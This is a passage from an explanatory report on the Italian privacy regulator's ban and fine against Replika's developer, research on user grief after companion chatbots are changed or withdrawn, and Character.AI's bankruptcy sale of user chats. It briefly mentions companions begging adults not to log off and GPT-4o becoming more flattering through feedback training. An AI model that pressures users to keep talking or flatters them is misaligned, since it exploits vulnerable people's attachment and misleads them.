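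The Garante started from press reports of tests on Replika and from app-store reviews in which users complained of sexual content. It found that Luka asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. If a user then said they were a child, Replika did not block them and kept giving replies that the Garante considered utterly unsuitable for children. Both big app stores listed Replika for people over 17, but Luka's terms of service let 13- to 17-year-olds use it with a parent's permission.

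The Garante was also concerned about adults. Luka promoted Replika as a way to lift users' mood and calm their anxiety, and the Garante reasoned that a product that affects people's moods could increase the risks to emotionally fragile users.

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as the person's consent or a contract with them. The Garante found that Luka's privacy policy disclosed too little for anyone to tell which basis the company was relying on. A contract could not be the basis for using children's data, because minors in Italy cannot validly agree to a service that takes so much of their personal data. Since Luka had no way of telling children from adults, the Garante applied the ban to every user in Italy.

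The ban took effect when Luka received the order. The company then had 20 days to report what it had done and to justify itself. Defying the ban would have been a crime in Italy and could also have led to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher.

### How Luka got the ban suspended

Luka blocked access to Replika from Italy, on both the app and the website. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), which imposed the fine, summarises the letters that followed.

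On March 31, 2023, Luka asked the Garante to lift the ban and listed the changes it had made, which included limiting sexual conversations to people who had been active users on February 1. Kuyda had offered those users their old companions back a week earlier, and Luka's request confirms that the offer included sexual content. The request also casts doubt on her statement to reporters that the filter had nothing to do with Italy, although a company that wants a regulator's approval has a reason to present any recent change as a response to the regulator.

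After a hearing on May 31, Luka went further and promised to stop sexual conversations for everyone in Italy and to offer a free version and a paid version that would be romantic but not sexual. Paying by card would serve as an extra age check.

On June 22, the Garante suspended the ban on six conditions. Luka had to:

- show Italian users an updated privacy policy before they registered
- put an age gate, which asks for a date of birth, on every registration page
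- add a "cooling-off period" so that a child whom the gate had turned away could not immediately try another date
- give users an easy way to see, correct and delete their data, or object to its use
- submit a plan for keeping out under-18s, possibly by analysing their language
- submit a plan for letting users report inappropriate replies

None of the conditions required Luka to remove sexual content for adults. Luka had volunteered that.

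In July, Luka reported that it had met all six conditions and would apply the new measures when it reopened in Italy. The Garante did not reimpose the ban in its 2025 decision, which doesn't give the date of the reopening.

### The decision of April 10, 2025

The Garante sent Luka formal charges on February 27, 2024. Luka neither replied nor asked for a hearing. The panel decided the case on April 10, 2025, and announced the result on May 19. It judged the app as it was on February 2, 2023, the date of the original order.

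The Garante first had to establish that it had jurisdiction. Luka had claimed in 2023 to have an establishment in the Netherlands, where some of its employees helped make decisions about data. If so, the Dutch authority would have led the case. The Garante rejected the claim because Luka gave no company name or address for the establishment and supplied no documents, and its terms of service described it as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. The Garante could therefore decide the case itself, since a company with no establishment in the EU answers separately to the authority of each country where it offers its service.

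| GDPR articles | What they require | What Luka had failed to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(a) on lawfulness, and 6 | A legal basis for each use of personal data | Match a legal basis to each use, or state any for developing its language model |
| 5(1)(a) on transparency, 12 and 13 | Clear information about what a company does with data, why and for how long | Provide a policy in Italian, say how long it kept data, or make clear that the app was for adults only |
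| 5(1)(c) | No more personal data than the purpose needs | Avoid collecting data from children, which an adults-only app did not need |
| 24 and 25(1) | Safeguards that match the risks, built in from the design stage | Check ages, or block users who said they were minors |

Luka's policy had listed three vague legal bases for using data: the service needed the data, the user had agreed, or data protection law "otherwise authorized" Luka to use it. The GDPR has no catch-all basis like the third. During the investigation, Luka said that it relied on contract for the conversations and on "legitimate interest" for developing the model. A company that claims a legitimate interest has to show that it needs the data and that users' rights don't outweigh its interest. Luka's risk assessment contained no such argument. It was also undated, so Luka could not use it to show that it had chosen a legal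 basis before February 2023.

The Garante concluded that Luka's policy was misleading because it told users that their data would go to the United States, but Luka later told the Garante that no transfer took place. This transparency finding is weaker than it looks, because Luka had also said that it stored the data on Amazon's servers in the United States. Its denial seems to have depended on a technical meaning of "transfer", which doesn't cover data that users send directly to a foreign company. An ordinary reader of the policy would have understood correctly where the data went.

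The age findings are stronger. Luka said that its mobile app had an age gate before the order and that a paywall kept minors from adult content. The Garante found no age check of any kind before it intervened. It addressed this problem under the data minimisation rule in Article 5(1)(c). Under that rule, a company whose app is only for adults should not hold data from any child's conversations.

The Garante used the same reasoning to drop its charges about children's consent. It held that Replika "was not, and is not, offered to minors", so Luka did not need a legal basis for using their data. That is hard to reconcile with the Garante's 2023 order, in which it noted that Luka's terms allowed teenagers to use the app with a parent's permission.

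By April 2025, Luka had corrected part of its privacy policy, but the Garante's technical staff could still get past Replika's age checks. Luka had told the Garante almost two years earlier that these measures were ready. A child could register with a false date of birth, later change it to the real one, and keep the account. Users could avoid the 24-hour cooling-off period by registering in a private browser window with a different email address, even an invented one. The language analysis responded only to users who said outright that they were under 18, and it only asked them to confirm that they were over 18.

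The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix the age check and the remaining faults in the policy, which was still only in English, and 60 days to report what it had done.

### How large was the fine?

The Garante blacked out the part of its published decision that explains how it arrived at the €5 million fine. In Italy, publishing a fine is an additional penalty, and according to a footnote, this penalty does not apply while an appeal is pending.

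2B Advice's *Replika massively violates GDPR* (2025), a second-hand account posted on a data-protection company's blog the day after the announcement, lists the usual factors, such as the gravity and duration of the breaches and the company's conduct. It adds that the Garante considered the case worse because of Luka's systematic disregard of basic requirements, the large number of users, including minors, and the app's international reach. It doesn't give a starting amount or Luka's turnover, so readers can't work out how the Garante arrived at the fine. *Key GDPR Fines in Mid-2025* (2025), on a consumer-law blog, wrongly puts the fine at half the legal maximum. The maximum for these breaches is at least €20 million, so Luka's fine was at most a quarter of it.

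The Italian data protection authority fined Replika's developer, Luka, $5.6 million (Insurance Journal, *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million*, 2025). Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, ranks the fine 16th of 543 in Italy and 74th of 3,051 overall (*Luka Inc* entry). The fine equals about 80,000 annual Replika subscriptions at the 2024 price, which is probably enough to make age checks worth their cost for a company of Luka's size.

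The Garante's next fine for a companion app was far smaller. It fined Character.AI's operator €158,000, about a thirtieth of Luka's fine, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* report of July 9, 2026. The failings were similar, including a deficient privacy notice and weak age checks, and Character.AI had many more users. The report gives no reason for the difference, so an operator comparing the two cases would have little idea how large a fine to expect for a missing age check.

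### The appeal, and a ruling about ChatGPT

No ruling on Luka's appeal appears to be public as of early December 2026, but a judgment in another case could help Luka if the company can prove its claim about the Netherlands.

In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT, partly for failing to check ages. OpenAI challenged the decision, and on March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled all of it. In February 2024, when the Garante's case was already under way, the Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's establishment in the EU. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before then, but the judge held that if the lead authority changes at any point before the final decision, the case must pass to the new one.

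The Garante's findings against Luka also concern breaches up to a fixed past date. If Luka had a genuine Dutch establishment before April 2025, the Garante could not defend the fine by arguing that the breaches predated it. But OpenAI had a named subsidiary and official recognition, while Luka had offered only an unsupported statement about its staff. The judgment also comes from a single first-instance judge, and other Italian courts need not follow it.

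The Court of Rome decided only on jurisdiction and never examined the alleged breaches, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). If Luka won on the same ground, the courts would also leave open whether an adults-only companion app must check ages under the GDPR.

### The inquiry into training

When it announced the fine, the Garante also opened a separate inquiry into the model behind Replika. According to its *AI* press release, the Garante asked Luka how it had assessed the risks, what kinds of data it had used, how it had protected the data during training, and whether it had anonymized them. The Garante left it to this inquiry to examine whether Luka had a valid legal basis at every stage of building and running the model. The Garante does not appear to have published a result.

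Luka had already described its method in 2023. The company collects users' reactions to individual replies, such as "love", "meaningless" or "offensive", and their ratings of whole conversations as happy, neutral or sad. It combines these with "snippets" of the conversation, removes names and other identifiers, and shuffles the snippets. On this basis, Luka told the Garante that it does not use personal data to develop the model.

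That claim has two weaknesses. Removing the identifiers is itself a use of personal data, which is presumably why Luka also claimed a legitimate interest in developing the model. And a snippet about someone's illness or affair may identify them even without a name.

This inquiry bears more directly on the commercial incentive than the fine does. The user reactions and ratings that Luka collects are the same kind of feedback that made OpenAI's GPT-4o more flattering in April 2025. If the Garante required consent for using them, Luka would lose the data of everyone who refused, but it could still train a model to please the users who agreed.

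### Did the Garante act too soon?

Luka had no chance to defend itself before the ban. The Garante cited the concrete risk to children as its reason but didn't explain in its order why that risk could not wait for a panel meeting. It described the app's faults and then declared the conditions for urgency met. Users had been complaining about unwanted sexual messages for almost two years. This supports the Garante's view that the harm was real, but also suggests that the authority could have spent another week or two on the case.

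Eight weeks after its Replika order, the Garante used the same urgent procedure to ban ChatGPT. Wery (2023), in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, called the ChatGPT decision rushed and poorly reasoned, and thought it missed the fundamental questions that AI raises under the GDPR. This criticism applies less to the Replika order, in which the Garante identified a simple fault that anyone could check by opening an account.

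Haste did affect the order's legal reasoning, though. The Garante declared that Luka had breached Articles 5, 6, 8, 9 and 25. The formal charges of 2024 did not include Article 9, which protects sensitive data such as information about health and sex life, and Article 8, on children's consent, was among the charges the Garante dropped in 2025. The remaining grounds would still have justified the ban, but if the Garante had heard Luka first, it might have written "may have breached", as it did when it looked back on the order in 2025.

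How long a ban lasts also matters. The Garante suspended its ban on ChatGPT after 12 days and its ban on Replika after 20 weeks. The complaint about the lack of a hearing doesn't apply to the fine, because Luka had a hearing in 2023 and ignored the charges in 2024.

### What the decision doesn't cover

The Garante found no breach over emotional dependence, the manipulation of adults or abrupt changes to a companion, so Luka could comply with every part of the 2025 order and still have its companions beg adults not to log off. The Garante repeatedly mentioned vulnerable people, and cited reports of self-harm linked to the chatbot as evidence of how serious the missing age check was.

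In February 2023, Robert Grosvenor of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal said that age checks could protect some of the most vulnerable people but would not address wider risks from AI, such as bias and discrimination (Inquirer, *Italy bans US-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*).

The Garante used data protection law because that is the law it enforces. The law was also practical in early 2023, when the EU had not yet adopted its AI Act, because it already applied to American companies that offered services to people in Italy and let the authority stop a service within days. But a regulator using it has to describe every harm as a misuse of data. This works well when children use an adults-only app, because the company should never have had their data, but less well when a lonely adult has agreed to the privacy policy.

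The GDPR might restrict companion apps more than the Garante's decision did. Article 5(1)(a) requires companies to use data lawfully, fairly and transparently. The Garante applied the fairness principle only to Luka's privacy policy, which it called incomplete and inaccurate, and left fairness out of its final list of breaches. A regulator could argue that it is unfair for a company to keep people talking or paying by using what they have confided to a companion. Article 9, which restricts the use of data about health and sex life, could also apply, because people tell companions about their mental health and their sex lives. Luka argued that users who volunteer such details give explicit consent by doing so. The Garante did not rule on that argument, which matters to every companion app in Europe.

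The Garante made no provision for Italians who were attached to their companions. Its ban applied to adults as well as children and took effect at once, so users had no time to say goodbye. They could not open the app at all, while users elsewhere still had companions that Luka's filter had changed.

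## How much harm do abrupt changes do to attached users?

Researchers have studied Luka's removal of erotic roleplay in February 2023 more closely than any other change to a companion app. De Freitas and colleagues analysed what users wrote about it at the time and ran surveys and experiments to find out how attached users are and why changes hurt them.

In one survey, 101 Replika users from Reddit rated eight relationships for closeness, support and satisfaction. On all three, they rated their companion above a close friend and below only a close family member. In another, 120 users rated from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn various things they were fond of if those things ceased to exist. Replika averaged 64, below a pet at 75 but above a favourite brand at 47, and also above apps, cars, game characters and voice assistants. Yet users expected to be about as disappointed at losing a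 favourite app or car as at losing Replika, so they seem to have meant something other than a customer's annoyance by mourning.

Both groups came from fan communities, and Replika's chief executive helped the researchers post the second survey in the company's official channels. People who spend time in these communities are probably more attached than the average user.

### What Replika's users wrote

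To study the update itself, the researchers collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. They used language models to classify the mood of each post and searched the text for particular words.

| | Before February 3 | After |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
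| Posts with mental-health terms, in total | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund, in total | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Negative posts rose sixfold, partly because people were posting four times as much overall. The share of posts that were negative rose from about a quarter to 38%. It stayed high nearly every day until the end of February, when the data stop, so the study can't show how long the increase lasted.

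The researchers checked whether the time of year or updates in general could explain the change. By their daily measure, the negative share rose 11 points after February 3, 2023. It fell one point over the same weeks of 2022, and four points after Luka added a feature called Ask Replika in June 2023. They also read 100 posts that the software had classified as sad. Of these, 65 did express sadness, 60 tied it to changes in the companion, and 40 described losing the companion altogether.

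The study's most alarming figures, those on mental health, are also its weakest. The researchers searched for phrases such as "I want to die" and "I feel alone". The share of posts containing them rose fivefold, which is unlikely to be chance, but the rise started from only four posts. Even if a different person wrote each of the 63 later posts, those people would be less than 2% of everyone who posted. The researchers also read 100 posts on serious subjects such as depression. Of these, 34 explicitly mentioned a mental-health struggle, and in almost all of those the poster blamed the changes to Replika.

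Far more people asked about refunds. But a count of posts misses anyone who was in distress and wrote nothing.

### Why a changed companion can feel like a lost one

De Freitas and his colleagues attribute the reaction to *identity discontinuity*, the user's sense that the companion is no longer the same one after a change. The idea comes from research showing that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by moral character and personality than by memories, including when a relative has a disease such as dementia. The update changed how a Replika companion treated the user but left its name, face and record of past conversations intact.

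*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of relationship research, describes a survey from the same project, conducted soon after the update. Users who felt more strongly that their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health. This is only a correlation, and users who already felt low might have judged the companion more harshly.

In an experiment that tested the cause directly, 320 users of various companion apps imagined that the company had updated their app that day. Some read that the companion had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together, and others read that it behaved as before. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the original version. All then rated how much they would mourn.

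| Imagined update | Mourning, no option to revert | Mourning, with the option |
|---|---|---|
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |

Having the option to revert the change reduced participants' mourning for a cold companion by about 12 points, but they still mourned it far more than an unchanged one. They also still felt that the companion's identity had changed. The researchers had expected the option to soften people's grief once they felt the loss, but their analysis suggested that it instead made people less likely to feel a loss at all. They settled on this explanation after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

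When nothing had changed, offering to restore the companion nearly doubled mourning. The researchers suspect that the offer made people wonder whether the company had altered something they hadn't noticed. Attaching a "restore my companion" button to every minor update might therefore worry people needlessly.

Changes meant as improvements can also hurt users. In another experiment, 302 companion users imagined either no change, a companion with much better language skills, or one that could talk with over 8,000 other people at once and be in love with more than 600 of them. Mourning averaged 14 with no change, 21 with better language skills and 40 with the companion that loved other people. Participants rated both upgrades as technical improvements, so an engineer who tests only whether a new version is more capable would miss this harm.

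Participants in both experiments read a two- or three-sentence description of an event and predicted how they would feel. They were also less involved with their companions than the forum users were. In the experiment on cold companions, most thought of theirs as a friend, and 77% had no subscription. The forum study covers reactions to a real loss but has no randomly chosen comparison group. Both kinds of evidence indicate that such changes cause grief, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how many users suffer it badly, or for how long.

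### The end of Soulmate

The companion app Soulmate shut down in September 2023, after about a week's notice. Jaime Banks, a Syracuse University researcher who studies people's relationships with machines, saw users discussing the closure online. She got ethics approval within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American, and 58 users answered her open-ended questions in the days before and after the app closed.

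Most described the loss as a death, and some meant this literally. Many planned for the end with their companions, and most coped by saving the companion's persona to recreate it on another platform. A week gave them enough time to do this and say goodbye. Replika's users had no chance to do either in February 2023, although their companions survived in altered form.

Banks's university says thousands of people used the app, so the 58 who chose to answer her questions may have been the most affected. She also had no comparison group. Her study is better evidence of what such a loss can mean to someone than of how often it does lasting damage.

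### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, and had the old model write its own eulogy in the launch demonstration. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from August 6 to 14. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described practical dependence, such as work that relied on it. One user wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." Demands for rights appeared in 28% of posts that complained of losing a choice and 15% of other posts, but Lai found no clear difference in how often the two groups expressed grief. Letting users choose between models again may therefore address the complaint about rights but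 leave people who lost a companion unhappy, unless the old model is one of the choices.

Those posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are hardly typical of ChatGPT's users. They were also writing for an audience. A Japanese commenter quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) said, "I cried all morning." That may be true, but such comments don't show how common this reaction was.

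Users could also lose GPT-4o while it was still available to select. In late September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Someone who relied on GPT-4o when upset could then find a different model replying.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time and preferred its warmth. The company added that it had since given newer models more personality, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. For every 100 million daily users, 0.1% is 100,000 people. If OpenAI's total included free users who couldn't select GPT-4o, the share among those who could was higher.

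Users protested again in February despite two weeks' notice of the retirement. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the February retirement, above the August level. This is poor evidence that notice doesn't help, because by February the campaign was six months old and well organised, and this time the removal was final. The number of posts is also a poor measure of distress, since it measures protest, which notice makes easier.

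Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship. Only 2% of all the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. One alternative was OpenAI's service for software developers, where GPT-4o remained available, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. But Wu notes that four days after the retirement, OpenAI also withdrew the developers' version that matched the one in ChatGPT. The newest version left was from November 2024. Users with the skill to set this up could still use GPT-4o, but not necessarily the version they had used in ChatGPT.

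*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compares Reddit posts about Replika's update with posts about ChatGPT's move to GPT-5. Both groups were angry, but Replika's users expressed more sadness, showed more signs of poor mental health and more often wrote that they had lost the companion entirely. We would expect this difference if harm depends on attachment, since most people use ChatGPT for things other than companionship. In both groups, users who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health in their posts.

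### Teenagers on Character.AI

Character.AI moved under-18s to a version with less romance and other mature content before it barred them from open-ended chat in November 2025, so some had already lost part of the relationship when the ban took effect.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) calls the ban "much-needed" but reports that several users described it as "absolute hell". The study draws on five Reddit communities, including Character.AI's, where people seldom prove their age. A few posts can't show how the excluded teenagers fared as a group, and some of them may have slept better. No published study appears to have followed these teenagers, which is a serious gap because the ban is the largest case so far of a company cutting young people off from companions to protect them.

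### Nineteen changes compared

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It lists 30 changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, from full shutdowns to new filters, and analyses the 19 of these changes that had enough Reddit data. The analysis covers 7.1 million posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. The researchers used software to estimate what share of each day's posts contained language typical of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. They scored the emotional tone of grief-related words separately.

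They then modelled the level of each kind of language on day *t*, counting from the day of the change:

level = *α* + *βt* + *λx* + *θ* + *ψt*

*α* is the forum's usual level and *β* is its existing trend. The term *λx* adjusts for what was happening in three unrelated forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. The last two terms, which apply only after the change, are the immediate jump (*θ*) and how much the trend shifts each day afterwards (*ψ*).

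The model measures levels as the logarithm of the odds, so a jump of 0.109 in suicidal language means the odds were multiplied by *e*^0.109, a rise of about 11.5%. If 100 in every 10,000 posts contained such language before, about 111 would afterwards. The odds rose by 10% for anxious language and 6% for stressed language. Average depression and loneliness showed no clear jump. The estimates are rough, and the plausible range for suicidal language runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise.

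The effects varied widely by type of change. Some changes removed or sharply restricted part of the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation. After these, the odds of suicidal language rose 46% more than after changes that left the relationship's features in place, and the odds of lonely language rose 35% more. Stress faded at a rate that would have cancelled the average jump in about 15 days, just after the study period ended.

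The study could exaggerate the harm for two reasons. Apart from complete losses of access, it included only changes that had provoked a documented backlash. Its software classifies posts by their words, and people who say that a company "killed" their companion may use some of the same words as people thinking of suicide. The study could also miss harm, because distressed people may leave the forum and a two-week window can't capture a slow decline.

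This evidence doesn't show how many people became ill. Finding out would require clinical questionnaires or diagnoses for the same people before and after a change, and no such study appears to exist as of early December 2026. Even a recent systematic review, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, describes its synthesis of the evidence as exploratory. Companies already randomise users to test how features affect engagement, and they could help fill this gap by surveying a random sample of users before and after a planned change.

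### Does grief show that the relationship should end?

Some people argue instead that anyone who can be devastated by a software update already depended on the software too much, and that an operator that goes to great lengths to spare their feelings is preserving a dependence it profits from. OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. One OpenAI employee posted that GPT-4o was badly aligned and that he hoped it "dies soon".

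Some users do sound dependent. Poonsiriwong and her colleagues quote one who kept rebuilding a lost companion from old conversations, only for it to fail again: "I'm addicted and I can't stop". But grief by itself is weak evidence of a disorder. People also grieve for friends and pets, and we don't conclude that those attachments were a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a 2026 paper on mental-health apps, treats distress after an app is suddenly withdrawn as an expected response, and separates it from signs of addiction such as loss of control and continued use despite harm. A user can grieve with or without those signs.

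Even if the objection is right about a particular user, it is a reason to end or limit the relationship, but not much of a reason to do so overnight. Doctors taper patients off sedatives, even ones they should never have prescribed. An abrupt change might also make an unhealthy attachment worse. In a summary by Harvard D3, De Freitas distinguishes secure from dysfunctional attachment and suggests that dysfunctional attachment can arise when a companion becomes unpredictable, for instance after a sudden update.

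How an operator should change a companion depends partly on why it is making the change. Giving users notice prolongs whatever the operator has decided to stop. That is tolerable if the aim is to save the cost of running an old model. But if the chatbot is encouraging children to hurt themselves, the operator should act at once and put its effort into helping the users it cuts off. Letting users revert to the old version is riskier still, because it can undo the protection altogether.

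### Notice, gradual withdrawal and the option to revert

Operators have tried several ways of softening a change, and researchers have tested some of them.

| Measure | Where operators have used it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Soulmate, about a week; GPT-4o in 2026, two weeks | One experiment found less sense of loss; forum data show no clear immediate benefit |
| Gradual withdrawal | Character.AI's daily limits before its ban on minors | No test found |
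| Option to revert | Replika in March 2023; GPT-4o in August 2025 | One experiment with imagined changes found less mourning |
| Practical help of any kind | Conversation export from the chatbot Pi | Forum data show a smaller rise in loneliness |

*No Time to Say Goodbye* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared ending an immersive AI interaction suddenly with ending it after a warning. The warning reduced feelings of loss, with an effect of 1.55 standard deviations for the people who felt most connected to the AI and 0.81 for the others. These are large effects, but losing a character in an experiment may be a poor guide to losing an AI partner after three years.

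Kim and her colleagues also found that giving the warning had no commercial cost. Do and colleagues found that operators gave users adequate information beforehand in only 10 of the 30 cases, which is hard to explain if Kim's result holds outside the laboratory. Operators may avoid giving notice because it gives users time to organise a protest or cancel their subscriptions, which an experiment would not pick up.

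In the forum data, a lack of notice made no clear difference to the immediate reaction. Depressed language then grew by about 1.4% a day compared with properly announced changes, though that estimate is also uncertain. A lack of practical help mattered more at the start. The odds of lonely language rose 49% more where operators offered none (plausible range 7% to more than double). "Help" covers data export, access to an old version, refunds, a farewell conversation and mental-health resources, so the result can't show which of them works.

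The option to revert has the best experimental support among companion users, and the Replika and GPT-4o cases show that operators can provide it. But it may have a drawback. In the posts Poonsiriwong and her colleagues read, people who believed a loss was reversible tended to get stuck trying to repair it, while those who thought it final were more likely to reflect and move on. People who had ended the relationship themselves expressed the most closure, perhaps because they had been ready to leave.

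These findings conflict less than they seem to. The people who got stuck mostly had no working way to return to the old version, and were trying to restore a companion with old transcripts and workarounds. An option to switch back would have spared them that, but a temporary option is dangerous because users can lose the companion again. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, began diverting some of its conversations in September and retired it the following February, so anyone attached to it went through the loss more than once. Operators that let users switch back should say from the start how long the option will last.

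Gradual withdrawal remains untested, but it could be studied in China. Two large chatbots there dropped their companion features on July 15, 2026, when new rules against services that "induce emotional dependence" took effect. According to Sixth Tone, Alibaba's Qwen shut its companions down immediately, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move theirs to a sister app before deleting them on October 15. Comparing the two groups of users would come closer than any existing study to showing whether extra time helps, but no one appears to have published such a comparison.

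## What happens to users when the operator goes bankrupt?

A bankrupt operator has little money to give users notice, keep old models running or help users move. Character Technologies, which owns and runs Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets, so users could keep talking to their companions while the company looked for a buyer.

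### Why the company ran out of money

Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, described its finances in a sworn declaration. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company took in $5.3 million in August 2026, $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so its monthly costs must have been about $13 million to $14 million. Computing made up 45% of costs. If that share held in August, computing alone cost about $6 million, more than the company's entire revenue that month.

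Advertising brought in less than half of what computing cost, and computing costs rise with every conversation, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out. An extra hour of chat with a free user probably cost the company more than it brought in, although the figures don't separate free users' computing from subscribers'. The company needed a larger share of paying users, more ads per conversation or cheaper replies. Koebler writes that the company had already made the product worse to save money, and that this did not work.

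Revenue was growing quickly. Monthly subscription income had been $0.6 million in January 2024, and advertising income rose fivefold in the 13 months to August 2026. The company barred minors from open-ended chats during those 13 months, which may have slowed advertising growth but did not stop it. Adams did not specify whether the company counted its 12 million monthly users before or after the ban, so that number can't show how much the ban reduced use.

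In a court application, Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). Adams told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company and that the litigation worried potential investors (KQED, *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*). The company's banker said that lawsuits and regulation had also put off buyers. Of 28 potential buyers, only one made an offer, which the company could not use (Rijo, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, 2026).

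The suits over children's deaths and self-harm therefore added legal bills and scared off the investors the company needed to cover its losses. But the business was unsustainable even without the legal costs, and an operator with the same safety record and cheaper computing might have survived.

### How the sale works

A bankrupt company can ask the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" under Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, which means the buyer gets the app without the old owner's debts or earlier claims against it. The seller first picks an opening bid, called a stalking horse, which sets the price others must beat. It then holds an auction, and a judge decides whether to approve the result.

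Character Technologies divided its assets into two lots. Disney opened the bidding for one with a $20 million offer for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the licence covers training and safety code but not user data or finished models. A year earlier, Disney had demanded that the company stop using its characters without permission.

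The other lot was the app itself. On November 14, the company chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm registered in Delaware the day before. Smirks and Pangs would receive $350,000 if another bidder won. The company asked the court to keep the firm's backer secret, arguing that the information was "commercially sensitive" (Hong, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, 2026). The judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer, which turned out to be the New York investment firm Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026).

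At the auction on December 1, Smirks and Pangs raised its offer to $24.7 million in cash, or over $32 million including non-cash consideration. It would get the website and apps, the brand, the AI models, adult users' accounts and chats, and 58 contracts for servers and other infrastructure. Immersive Holdings, which bid $22.5 million plus non-cash consideration, will become the buyer if the deal falls through. Disney won its licence for $20 million.

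The court has not yet approved either sale. Judge Brendan Shannon will consider both on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete them around December 31.

Disney hired the company's previous chief executive before the bankruptcy, and Harrison Dupré reports that it plans to take on most of the staff. If that happens, Smirks and Pangs would own the content filters and crisis tools without employing many of the people who built them. That could make it hard to keep every protection working, even for a buyer that wanted to.

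### What the company told its users

The company posted *An Update on Character.ai* on the day of the filing. It told users that the app was still running, that subscriptions remained active and that billing was unchanged "for now". It intended to tell subscribers in advance about any change affecting paid features. The company also said that its privacy policy still applied, that users could delete their accounts or export their data, and that it would shut the app down if nobody made a workable offer to keep it going. The post linked to a page of resources for people who needed support.

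This was more than Replika's users got in February 2023, but it left out what an attached user would most need to know. The company did not promise to keep the service running for a minimum period after deciding to close, or mention refunds or a way to take a companion elsewhere. It may have been unable to promise a date because it didn't know whether a buyer would appear or how long its money would last.

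Users had little practical chance to influence the sale. Character.AI counted about 163 million current and past users but did not treat them as creditors, meaning people it owed money. It planned to inform them through blog posts and links in the app instead of by mail (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). Someone who had stopped using the app in 2024 would probably not see these notices.

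On November 5, the company posted the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), a long legal document. Anyone objecting to the sale had to file a written objection with the court in Wilmington by November 18. The company named the bidder for the app only four days before that deadline and filed the contract two days later.

### Who gets the chat histories?

In late November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the proposed terms. They said the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. These figures appear to be the March 2025 counts from Kentucky's complaint.

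According to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026), the chats include sexual exchanges and conversations in which people told "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The records also contain IP addresses, location-related data and the risk scores the company assigned to users it flagged. A new operator might need the risk scores to keep protecting those users, but the scores would also show it which users were most vulnerable.

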